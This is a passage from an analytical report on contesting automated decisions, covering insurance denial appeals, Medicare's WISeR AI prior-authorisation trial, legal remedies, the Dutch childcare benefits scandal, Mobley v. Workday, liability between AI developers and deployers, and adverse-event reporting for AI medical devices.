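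| Programme | Year | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers | 2025 | 12% | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers | 2025 | 14% | Not published | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplaces, largest insurers | 2025 | 18% | Not published | 43% |
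| Traditional Medicare | 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

The fall in Medicare Advantage reversals from 81 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2025 may not be real. The 2024 figure includes partial reversals and pools all insurers' appeals, while the 2025 figure covers only standard, non-urgent requests and is an average weighted by membership. Weighting by membership also raises the denial rate, because it gives more weight to UnitedHealth than a total of requests would. UnitedHealth is the largest insurer and had only about one request per member in 2024, but it refused an unusually high share of them.

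None of these figures separates refusals by software from refusals by people. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with technology such as AI.

Results in other fields vary just as much. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2013 study, about four in five participants who disputed an entry in their credit reports got some change, but they had an assistant's help. In a 2015 follow-up, nearly 70 percent of 121 people with unresolved disputes still believed that something in their report was wrong. The three main credit bureaus reported giving relief in nearly 25 percent of the complaints that the CFPB sent them in 2019, and in less than 2 percent in 2021. British claimants have recently won about two thirds of tribunal hearings over personal independence payment, a disability benefit.

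### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

An insurer that loses 80 percent of appeals may have been wrong in a larger or smaller share of all its refusals. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 800 of those refusals. Even if the reviewers are always right, we can't be certain from the appeals how many of the other 9,000 refusals were wrong.

| Share of the 9,000 unchallenged refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals in total | Overall error rate |
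|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,700 | 17% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 80% |
| All | 9,800 | 98% |

If *a* is the share of people who appeal, *r* the reversal rate and *u* the unknown error rate among people who do not appeal, the overall error rate is

e = a × r + (1 − a) × u

The reversal rate among appeals equals the error rate among all decisions only if people who appeal and people who don't are equally likely to have a good case. The two groups usually differ, since people have more reason to appeal when the error is obvious. But the least educated or most seriously ill people may have good cases and never appeal.

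Reviewers also make mistakes. If they reverse 90 percent of wrong refusals and 10 percent of correct ones, 800 reversals imply that 875 of the 1,000 challenged refusals were wrong. The possible share of wrong refusals among all 10,000 then becomes roughly 9 to 99 percent.

If every partial reversal counts as an error, applying the formula to the 2024 Medicare Advantage figures gives an error rate between about 9 and 98 percent. So although the plaintiffs in *Lokken* allege that more than 90 percent of appealed nH Predict denials were reversed, they cannot infer from this alone that the algorithm was wrong 90 percent of the time.

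A random sample of refusals gives a better estimate of how many are wrong than the success rate of appeals does. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. It found that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, whereas more than eight in ten appeals succeeded that year. The error rate among unchallenged cases was much higher in Michigan, where the unemployment agency eventually reversed most of the computer's fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

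A reversal may not show that the first decision was wrong on the information available, because the reviewer may have learned something new. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents. For years, the most common reason British tribunals recorded for overturning disability decisions was what the claimant told them in person.

### Why so few people appeal

In a 2023 KFF survey, about six in ten insured adults did not know they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. People who do appeal have to meet a deadline, find documents and sometimes persuade a doctor to write a letter, often while they are ill. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) treats this burden on patients and doctors as part of the problem with AI-assisted denials.

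Giving up can be sensible when the loss is small. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a $600 scan, and appealing would cost the patient $200 in lost pay and fees. If she thinks she has a 30 percent chance of winning, the appeal is worth $180 to her, which is less than it costs. If she thinks she has an 80 percent chance, it is worth $480. Publishing reversal rates could therefore encourage more appeals, though her own chance may be lower than the published rate if mostly people with strong cases appeal.

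Clearer letters probably help, since a simpler letter persuaded more people to claim an American tax credit, but that experiment did not involve appeals. The effect of legal help is uncertain. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), Greiner and Pattanayak studied appeals over unemployment benefits in which a Harvard student clinic offered to represent people chosen at random. The offer made no detectable difference to their chances of winning, and it delayed the decision. Most people in both groups won, and many of those without an offer found help elsewhere, so the result may not apply to harder cases.

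Automatic referral to an outside reviewer removes much of the burden of appealing. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. KFF reports the inspector general's suggestion that this may encourage plans to take the first appeal more seriously, which would help explain why they reverse more refusals than Medicaid and marketplace insurers. The three programmes have different patients and rules, so the comparison is only suggestive. The patient still has to make the first appeal, whereas Michigan's later review corrected decisions even for people who had taken no action.

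### Medicare's trial of AI in approving treatment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-state trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Private companies use AI to assess requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. CMS chose these services because it thinks doctors often provide them unnecessarily.

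*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, explains the procedure. A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. If the company rejects an advance request, the request can be sent again with more evidence. If the treatment goes ahead without approval, Medicare will deny the claim, and the denial can be appealed through the existing process. Someone therefore has to provide the treatment and risk not being paid before there is a claim to appeal.

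CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial. But the companies that supply the software earn a share of the spending they avert, so they have a financial interest in the result. If an appeal reverses a denial, they get nothing for it. That penalty looks weak, because in traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation schemes, appeals reversed only 1,323 of 72,029 denials in 2022. At that rate, a company would lose its payment on fewer than two denials in 100, though it would also lose payments when repeat requests succeeded. Low scores for timeliness and accuracy reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to records obtained by the digital-rights group EFF.

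The same records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one answer took 83 days when it should have taken three. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. The Arizona contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters to patients or doctors. The Washington contractor, Virtix, had sent blank or incomplete ones, which make a decision hard to appeal. Zyter said that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) reported that companies often met the three-day limit by issuing an initial denial and making the doctor apply again.

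The trial reduced treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the first six months. Steroid injections fell by 7 percent in the trial states and rose by 14 percent elsewhere, while the other targeted services fell by 22 percent in the trial states and 4 percent elsewhere. Services that CMS had considered including but left out changed little, which suggests that the new reviews caused the drop. The effect weakened in the second quarter. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they went without. If doctors stopped requesting some treatments because they expected a refusal, those patients had no denial to appeal, so reversal rates do not include them.

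The trial may not last. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but a House committee had approved a ban on funding it. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Appeals written by AI

Patients have begun to use AI too. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) presents it as a way to fight back against insurers that use AI to deny care. Some people ask a general chatbot, while others use a specialised service such as Fight Health Insurance or Claimable. These tools can turn a denial letter and medical records into an appeal that cites the insurer's policy and relevant research. They mainly reduce the time and skill an appeal takes. In the example of the 600-dollar scan, cutting the cost of appealing from 200 dollars to 50 would make an appeal worthwhile even with a 30 percent chance of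 winning.

The likely result is more appeals. Medicare Advantage patients and doctors filed about 470,000 appeals in 2024. If AI doubled that number and each extra appeal took an hour to review, insurers would need about 260 more full-time reviewers in total. The plans have 33 million members between them and could afford this, although many of the reviewers would have to be clinicians. A small benefits tribunal with a long waiting list would find it much harder to handle twice as many cases.

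The reversal rate would fall if the tools encouraged people with weak cases to appeal, and rise if they helped people with strong cases supply missing documents. Neither change would mean that the first decisions had become better or worse. Chatbots sometimes invent studies, and a letter that cites one gives the insurer an easy reason to reject it.

Credit reporting shows how deployers may respond to large numbers of similar appeals. Credit repair companies have long sent bureaus similar disputes in bulk for their customers, and American law lets bureaus dismiss disputes they reasonably consider frivolous. The CFPB found in 2022 that the bureaus had often failed to respond properly to complaints when they suspected a third party was involved, which is one reason relief fell so sharply. An insurer might similarly dismiss appeals that read as if a chatbot wrote them, including those from honest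 patients.

AI may also help reviewers keep up. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking debt cases in which the person sued never replied, which allows a court to rule for the creditor without hearing the other side. People using it were 6 percent more accurate at judging whether a case met the legal requirements, and took over 25 percent less time. The assistant did not clearly save time in checking whether the person had agreed to the debt or whether the company suing owned it, two questions the absent person would have wanted the court to examine.

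## What a successful challenge brings and who pays

A successful challenge can bring six remedies. Suppose Lena, the invented applicant whose file contains another woman's court judgment, persuades the bank that it made a mistake. The bank can correct her data, make a fresh decision, or change the result and grant the loan. It can also compensate her for what the refusal cost her, or apologise. A court or regulator may order the bank to change or stop using the system, which helps later applicants more than Lena. A fresh decision is worth less to her than a changed result, because the bank may refuse her again. Both come too late if she needed the loan for a house that somebody else has since bought, in which case only compensation is much use to her.

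| Remedy | GDPR | US credit law | Administrative law | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh decision | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions | If the lender agrees or a court orders it | The usual result when a court quashes a decision | No right to a new reading |
| Changed result | Usually up to the deployer | If the lender agrees or a court orders it | From a tribunal that can replace the decision | – |
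| Corrected data | Yes | In a credit report | Usually through the new decision | In her medical records |
| Compensation | For damage caused by an infringement | For losses, with limited punitive damages | Needs a separate legal ground | By suing the manufacturer or hospital |
| Apology | Can count as compensation | Voluntary | Voluntary, or on an ombudsman's recommendation | Voluntary |
| Order to change or stop the system | From a data protection authority | From a court or regulator | From a court | From a regulator |

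### Compensation under the GDPR and US credit law

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation for financial or other damage caused by an infringement of the regulation. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings, and a man it had linked to a political party claimed 1,000 euros for the upset. The CJEU held that he had to prove an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between them, but that the damage did not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. A company escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. In a Latvian case in 2024, the court added that an apology can be enough if it fully makes up for non-financial harm.

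Causation is the hardest thing for a refused borrower to prove. A bank may break Article 22 by letting software refuse her when no exception applies, but if a loan officer would have refused her too, the infringement cost her nothing. Even a good claim may be small. If she borrowed 10,000 euros elsewhere for five years at 9 percent instead of 5 percent, she paid about 1,130 euros more in interest, which may not cover a lawyer's bill.

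American law deals with small claims partly by setting damages amounts in statute. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a borrower can recover her losses and legal costs, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, so 100,000 refused applicants would get at most $5 each on top of their losses. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a consumer recover $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving financial loss.

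Federal courts require some concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for that error, because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. This makes sense as a rule about injury, though the others had the same false entry in their files and avoided that injury only by luck.

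### Why a quashed decision can come back unchanged

When a court quashes an official decision, it usually sends the matter back to the authority. The judge has found that the authority acted unlawfully, perhaps by giving no reasons, but has not decided whether the person qualifies for the benefit in dispute. The authority can then reach the same result lawfully.

In *Chenery* in 1943, the US Supreme Court limited authorities to the reasons they gave at the time and rejected the Securities and Exchange Commission's reasoning. The commission reconsidered, reached the same result for different reasons, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947. An authority that loses because it gave no reasons for an automated refusal could do the same in an afternoon by running an explanation program on the old output, attaching the list of factors and sending the refusal again. English judges must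 generally refuse any remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different.

Sending a case back still helps the claimant if she can add evidence, if payments continue in the meantime, or if the new reasons contain a mistake she can identify. She gains more if the tribunal can substitute its own decision.

A claimant who gets a decision quashed is not normally compensated for the months without money. In England, compensation requires a separate ground, such as negligence or a breach of human rights. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed people wrongly accused by the state's unemployment system to seek damages under the state constitution. However, American officials can often claim immunity when sued personally.

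### Patients and Riegel v. Medtronic

In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment, and he needed emergency surgery. He and his wife sued the company under New York law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law barred their claims. The FDA had approved the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding review, and a jury that found the design unsafe would in effect have imposed a requirement different from the FDA's. Patients can still sue over such a device if the manufacturer broke a federal rule and state law imposes the same duty.

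The majority reasoned that the FDA weighs a device's benefits for all patients, whereas a jury sees only the patient the device injured. The objection is that approval rests on what the agency knew at the time, and faults may appear only after years of use. The ruling also leaves some injured patients with nobody to sue if their doctor was not negligent.

Most AI devices have reached the American market by a quicker route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court allowed claims over such a device in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), so *Riegel* probably does not bar claims by most patients whose scans were misread by software. These patients must still prove that the software was defective and that the defect harmed them, and the hospital and the manufacturer may blame each other. In Europe, the revised Product Liability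 Directive will make it easier to prove a defect in newer products.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

One of the largest attempts to compensate people for wrong official decisions is under way in the Netherlands. Dutch parents receive a childcare benefit in advance and account for their costs afterwards. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax authority reclaimed the benefit from tens of thousands of parents, often over small mistakes. Officials read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove part of the costs had to repay the benefit for the whole year. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld that reading until October 2019. Officials refused payment plans to parents whom they accused of acting intentionally or with gross negligence. Many families lost homes, jobs or relationships.

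From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant was a Dutch national. It ruled this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials did not learn why an application had scored highly.

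Officials used the model to choose whom to examine, but made the decisions themselves. Many of the worst cases began when officials investigated childcare agencies and stopped the benefit for an agency's clients as a group. The all-or-nothing rule would have ruined these families whether or not a model had selected them. Appeals did little good because the courts accepted the rule, so a low reversal rate in those years would not have shown that the decisions were sound.

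In December 2020, after a parliamentary inquiry, the government promised each victim at least 30,000 euros. It resigned the following month. The scheme also cancels debts, and one of its aims is to acknowledge the injustice, according to the progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Most of the figures below come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), in which the government answers questions from the lower house of parliament.

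| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parents recognised as victims by the end of 2025 | 43,753 |
| Average payment after a full assessment | About €40,400 |
| Main compensation paid by the end of 2025 | Over €1.7 billion |
| Average settlement for additional damage through the foundation SGH | Over €76,000 |
| Total cost of the operation by the end of 2025 | About €6.9 billion |
| Budget for the whole operation | About €11.3 billion |

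The main compensation accounts for only about a quarter of the cost. The rest has gone on other items, including debts, additional damage, payments to children, local support and administration.

A flat sum was meant to be quick, since parents did not have to prove their losses to get it. But somebody still had to decide who was a victim, and some of those decisions were wrong. A quick first check turned down 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, about a third of all recognised victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, relying on seven people closely involved and on internal documents, reported that the state had also recognised parents who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises NRC as reporting that there were at least 20,000 such parents and that dealing with them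 delayed help for real victims. At 30,000 euros or more each, that would be at least 600 million euros.

In a letter to parliament of 3 July, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), the minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, called the newspaper's account incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit the authority had stopped, apparently without first asking them for information. Palmen argued that postal records found since then show only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. Only a new assessment of every parent could settle the number, and Palmen has refused to order one because parents were promised they could keep the money. That seems fair to people who once had to repay benefits over a missing receipt, but it means nobody will know how far the scheme overpaid.

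Delay has been the more persistent failure. By the end of 2025, courts had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them, according to answers published by the Tweede Kamer. Parents can collect penalty payments when the agency is late. The Council of State concluded on 3 June 2026 that these payments no longer worked as an incentive, but at least two district courts have kept imposing them (Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026)).

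Parents whose losses exceeded the standard compensation can claim for additional damage, and more than 20,000 had done so by June 2026. Palmen estimated that the committee originally handling these claims would have needed another 10 to 20 years. A letter published by Tweede Kamer (2026) describes the two simpler routes that replace it, which share a set of flat rates. One is a government website, where parents can get an offer within a month. The other is the foundation SGH, where parents tell their story in person and wait about three times as long. Four in five choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), which is understandable given that the state once called them fraudsters. But SGH finishes about 300 claims a month and needs to finish at least 675. At the present rate, it would take two years to finish the 7,250 claims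 it had in July.

The government still aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that the government was likely to miss that date, and that each extra year would cost about 200 million euros. A bill sent to parliament the same month would set clearer steps and deadlines for support from municipalities (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

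Some families have gone to court for their actual losses. A couple from Nijverdal won a ruling in 2023 that the state had acted unlawfully. They were still seeking full damages three years later, when an independent investigation linked the family's psychological harm to the scandal (Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026)). On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published an interim judgment in favour of a victim's children. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports that, according to the court, the state could have foreseen that reclaiming money from their mother for years would harm them. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, ask the government about the ruling, which could matter to many other children.

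Money cannot repair all the harm. The government had promised to review the files of all victims' children who had been taken into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that this would not happen for now.

### Mobley v. Workday

Dutch taxpayers bear the cost because the state made the decisions. When the organization that made a decision relied on an outside firm's model, the person affected might prefer to sue that firm. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, is trying to do this in California (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In 2023 he sued Workday, which sells personnel systems to large employers, rather than the employers that had turned him down. He says Workday's screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*,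 2026).

Workday's main defence is that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If employers had given Workday their traditional task of rejecting candidates, federal discrimination law could apply to it directly. She thought treating software differently from a human doing the same job could gut that law. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

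The latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, widened the case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin applied California's discrimination law to Workday even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because the alleged conduct took place at its California headquarters. She called the company's argument against this "odd", since it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and other countries (Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps to proceed, but dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly.

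None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminated. Workday denies that it did and says its tools assess only qualifications. But the case shows why suing a developer can be practical. If Mobley had brought 100 separate claims, an employer could have explained away each rejection on its own. A single claim against Workday may reveal a pattern across employers, if there is one.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

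In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims against developers and deployers easier. If a person proved that a firm had breached a duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, and that the output had harmed her, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output. The firm could have rebutted this presumption. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

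Industry groups had argued that the directive would add little to the AI Act and the new product liability rules. That is plausible for physical injuries but much less so for a lost job or loan, because the product rules do not cover such losses and the AI Act contains no right to compensation. Outside data protection and discrimination law, a person who loses a job or loan therefore depends on the ordinary liability rules of her own country.

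### Charging the deployer, the developer or both

The case for making the deployer pay is that it chose the software, set the threshold and profits from the decisions. The affected person also knows who the deployer is. A deployer that has to pay for mistakes has a reason to test a product before buying it and to give reviewers enough time. The main objection is that a small employer can't test a model the way its developer can, and may go bankrupt before it has paid everyone.

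The developer should sometimes pay. In a hypothetical case, fifty employers use the same model, and a fault in it causes 20,000 euros of harm a year at each. Fixing the fault would cost 200,000 euros. No single employer would spend that to avoid a bill of 20,000, but a developer facing the full million would. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, which in this case is the developer.

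The developer should not have to pay if one employer caused the fault by feeding the model outdated records or setting its threshold too high. The developer may not know about the mistake. Making the developer pay would also leave the employer with little reason to take care, and could discourage firms from selling models to customers they can't supervise.

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, if several organisations are responsible for the same damage, each owes the person harmed the full amount, and whichever pays can recover the others' shares. The person doesn't have to find out whether, for example, the bank or the scoring agency made the mistake. But the article covers only organisations that process personal data or have it processed for them, so it doesn't cover a developer that sells a program and never handles the applicants' data.

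Under joint liability, if one firm is insolvent, the other pays for both, even if its share of the blame was small. Contracts can also prevent one firm from recovering the other's share. Software suppliers often cap their liability to a customer at the fees it has paid, so an employer that paid 10,000 euros for a model and owed applicants 300,000 might recover only 10,000. Legislators could forbid such caps for harm to third parties, though developers would probably raise their prices in response.

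Even so, joint liability seems the best of the three for an affected person, because she can be paid before the firms settle their dispute. Similarly, the British state has been compensating subpostmasters, while Fujitsu accepted only in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute.

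## How medical device complaints reach the manufacturer

Compensating a patient does not change the software that misread her scan, so the next patient may get the same wrong result. Of the four legal systems, only medical device law is designed to prevent such repeat errors. Regulators built its complaint system around hardware such as stents and hip implants, and it handles broken parts better than software that runs normally but gives a wrong answer.

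### From the patient to the complaint file

In the United States, a patient whose biopsy found cancer eight months after software cleared her scan can complain to the hospital, the manufacturer or the FDA, but neither she nor her doctor is personally required to. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the reporting duties of the hospital and the manufacturer.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
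|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or individual doctor | Any problem | Hospital, manufacturer or FDA | Voluntary |
| Hospital | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A malfunction that hurt nobody | FDA or manufacturer | Voluntary |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurred | FDA | 30 days |
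| Manufacturer | An event that needs urgent action to protect the public | FDA | 5 working days |

A delayed cancer diagnosis can count as a serious injury, a term that covers life-threatening conditions and permanent damage. To report it, the hospital needs only information that reasonably suggests the software may have contributed, not proof that it was at fault. But someone has to connect the delay to the software, and the patient's oncologist may not know that software read the earlier scan.

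If a radiologist catches a tumour that the software missed, nobody is hurt and the hospital does not have to tell anyone, even though the manufacturer could learn as much from that case as from one in which the patient fell ill.

Any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a device is unsafe, ineffective or unreliable counts as a complaint, so a phone call from the patient to the manufacturer is enough. The manufacturer must then work out whether it has to report the event. The rule *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), also requires it to ask for missing information, investigate each reportable event and evaluate the cause.

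Another rule, eCFR's *Control of records*, lists what the manufacturer must record, including the details of the complaint, any corrective action and "any reply to the complainant", but it does not require the manufacturer to reply. The manufacturer can also skip an investigation if it has already investigated a similar complaint and records why that was enough. This makes sense for repeated reports of a broken cable, but it is riskier for software, because two missed tumours may look like the same complaint even though one hospital had a new scanner and the other had a patient with an unusual type of cancer.

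### The 2026 change to the quality rules

These record-keeping duties are part of the FDA's rules on how manufacturers control quality, which changed on 2 February 2026. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* explains that the agency adopted ISO 13485, an international standard that many other regulators already use, and kept some requirements of its own. The old version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required a "formally designated unit" to handle complaints and write down spoken ones. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions* describes the old and new requirements as "substantially similar".

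Two differences could still help with software. The ISO definition of a complaint expressly includes poor usability, which would cover a doctor's report that an alert is easy to overlook. FDA inspectors can also now read internal audits and management reviews that manufacturers could previously withhold. Those documents, which patients cannot see, may show whether complaints about a model ever reached a manager who could have it changed.

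### Correction and recall

If the investigation finds a fault, the manufacturer usually decides how to respond, and may change the software, warn users or withdraw the product. It normally has ten working days to tell the FDA about a step it takes to reduce a risk to health. The FDA can order a recall, but nearly all recalls are voluntary.

A recall can be a "correction", which under the regulations includes modifying, relabelling or inspecting a device without sending it back, so a software recall is often an update or a new warning. The manufacturer notifies the hospitals that use the product. Device law doesn't oblige those hospitals to reread the scans that the faulty version cleared, and a patient whose tumour it missed may learn nothing from the recall.

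The EU calls its version of this system vigilance. Manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone died or their health unexpectedly got seriously worse, and two if there is a serious threat to public health. A national authority that receives a patient's report of an incident must inform the manufacturer. European field safety corrective actions are roughly equivalent to recalls, according to *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the consultancy Hardian Health. European authorities publish the notices that manufacturers send to customers about these actions.

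European manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents. This is the closest either system comes to detecting a gradual loss of accuracy, but someone still has to notice the individual incidents.

### What the American reports contain

The FDA has long published reports about devices in a database called MAUDE. In March 2026 it launched a replacement, AEMS, which was due to take over device reports by the end of May and publish reports in real time. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, predicts that the new system will make patterns easier to search and chart, and will include device reports going back to 1986. AEMS does not change who must report or when, so it will not by itself fill the gaps in what people send.

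Reports about AI medical devices often lack basic information. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, started from the roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Their final dataset linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. None of the reports recorded where the event happened. Almost a third gave no date, compared with 22 percent for devices in general, and at least 65 percent left unclear whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43 percent in general. A manufacturer that doesn't know where its software failed can hardly tell whether the local patients, scanner or staff differed from those in its tests.

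The reports also came from very few products. A system for identifying microbes accounted for 319 and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together almost two thirds. The paper attributes more than 98 percent of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the four largest product categories account for only 82 percent. Even so, most AI devices had few or no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* similarly found reports for only 36 devices, about 5 percent of its sample. The other devices may be safe or little used, or their errors may go unnoticed.

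A product with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. Users of the glucose monitor sometimes blamed themselves, for instance for using an expired test strip, and its manufacturer may be conscientious about reporting. The only two deaths in the dataset were of people who used that monitor, but neither report attributed the death to it. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two reports, but both were about emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

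Babic and colleagues consider one report of a missed diagnosis misclassified. In January 2019 a patient got a negative result from HeartFlow, a heart scan analysis, and later developed serious chest pain. Another scan showed that the first result was wrong. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the mistake to an analyst, so the researchers argue that the report should not have listed an injury from the device. Their view seems too strict, because the reporting rules also cover user error, and a false result puts a patient in the same danger whether an analyst or an algorithm produced it.

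*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat, Fong and Ratwani, 2024) examined 429 reports about AI devices to find problems with the AI. It judged 108 of them, or 25.2 percent, to be possibly related to the AI, and another 148 had too little information to tell. Even when a report is possibly related to the AI, an engineer can do little with it unless it identifies the input, the output and the software version.

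An earlier study by Lyell and colleagues suggests that engineers should look beyond the algorithm. The study analysed 266 events. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* reports that 82 percent of them involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, such as poor images, while 11 percent involved problems with the device itself, including its algorithm. Mistakes in how people used the devices were less common but more likely to harm patients.

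The manufacturer also investigates its own product. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one of these events. It attributed some of the others to the way data was displayed and told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some incidents. The company may be right, but it did not fully explain each case, and a confusing display can also cause doctors to miss an abnormal rhythm.

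The FDA has fewer specialists to check such conclusions than it used to. Reuters found that a unit testing medical AI lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in early 2025. The health department said it was still recruiting.

### The TruDi surgery system

The hardest reports to interpret concern TruDi, a navigation system that helps surgeons see where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for instruments inside patients' heads.

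Two of the patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, had strokes after operations in 2022 and 2023 that allegedly damaged a carotid artery. Both are suing in Texas. Fernihough's lawsuit alleges that the surgeon had warned Acclarent of unresolved problems and that the company had set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether he gave the warning. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to the injuries.

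Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but the database does not include the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi about nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would have stayed the same. The FDA sometimes gets several reports of one incident, and lawsuits may prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored. The two strokes are also weaker evidence because the same surgeon performed both operations.

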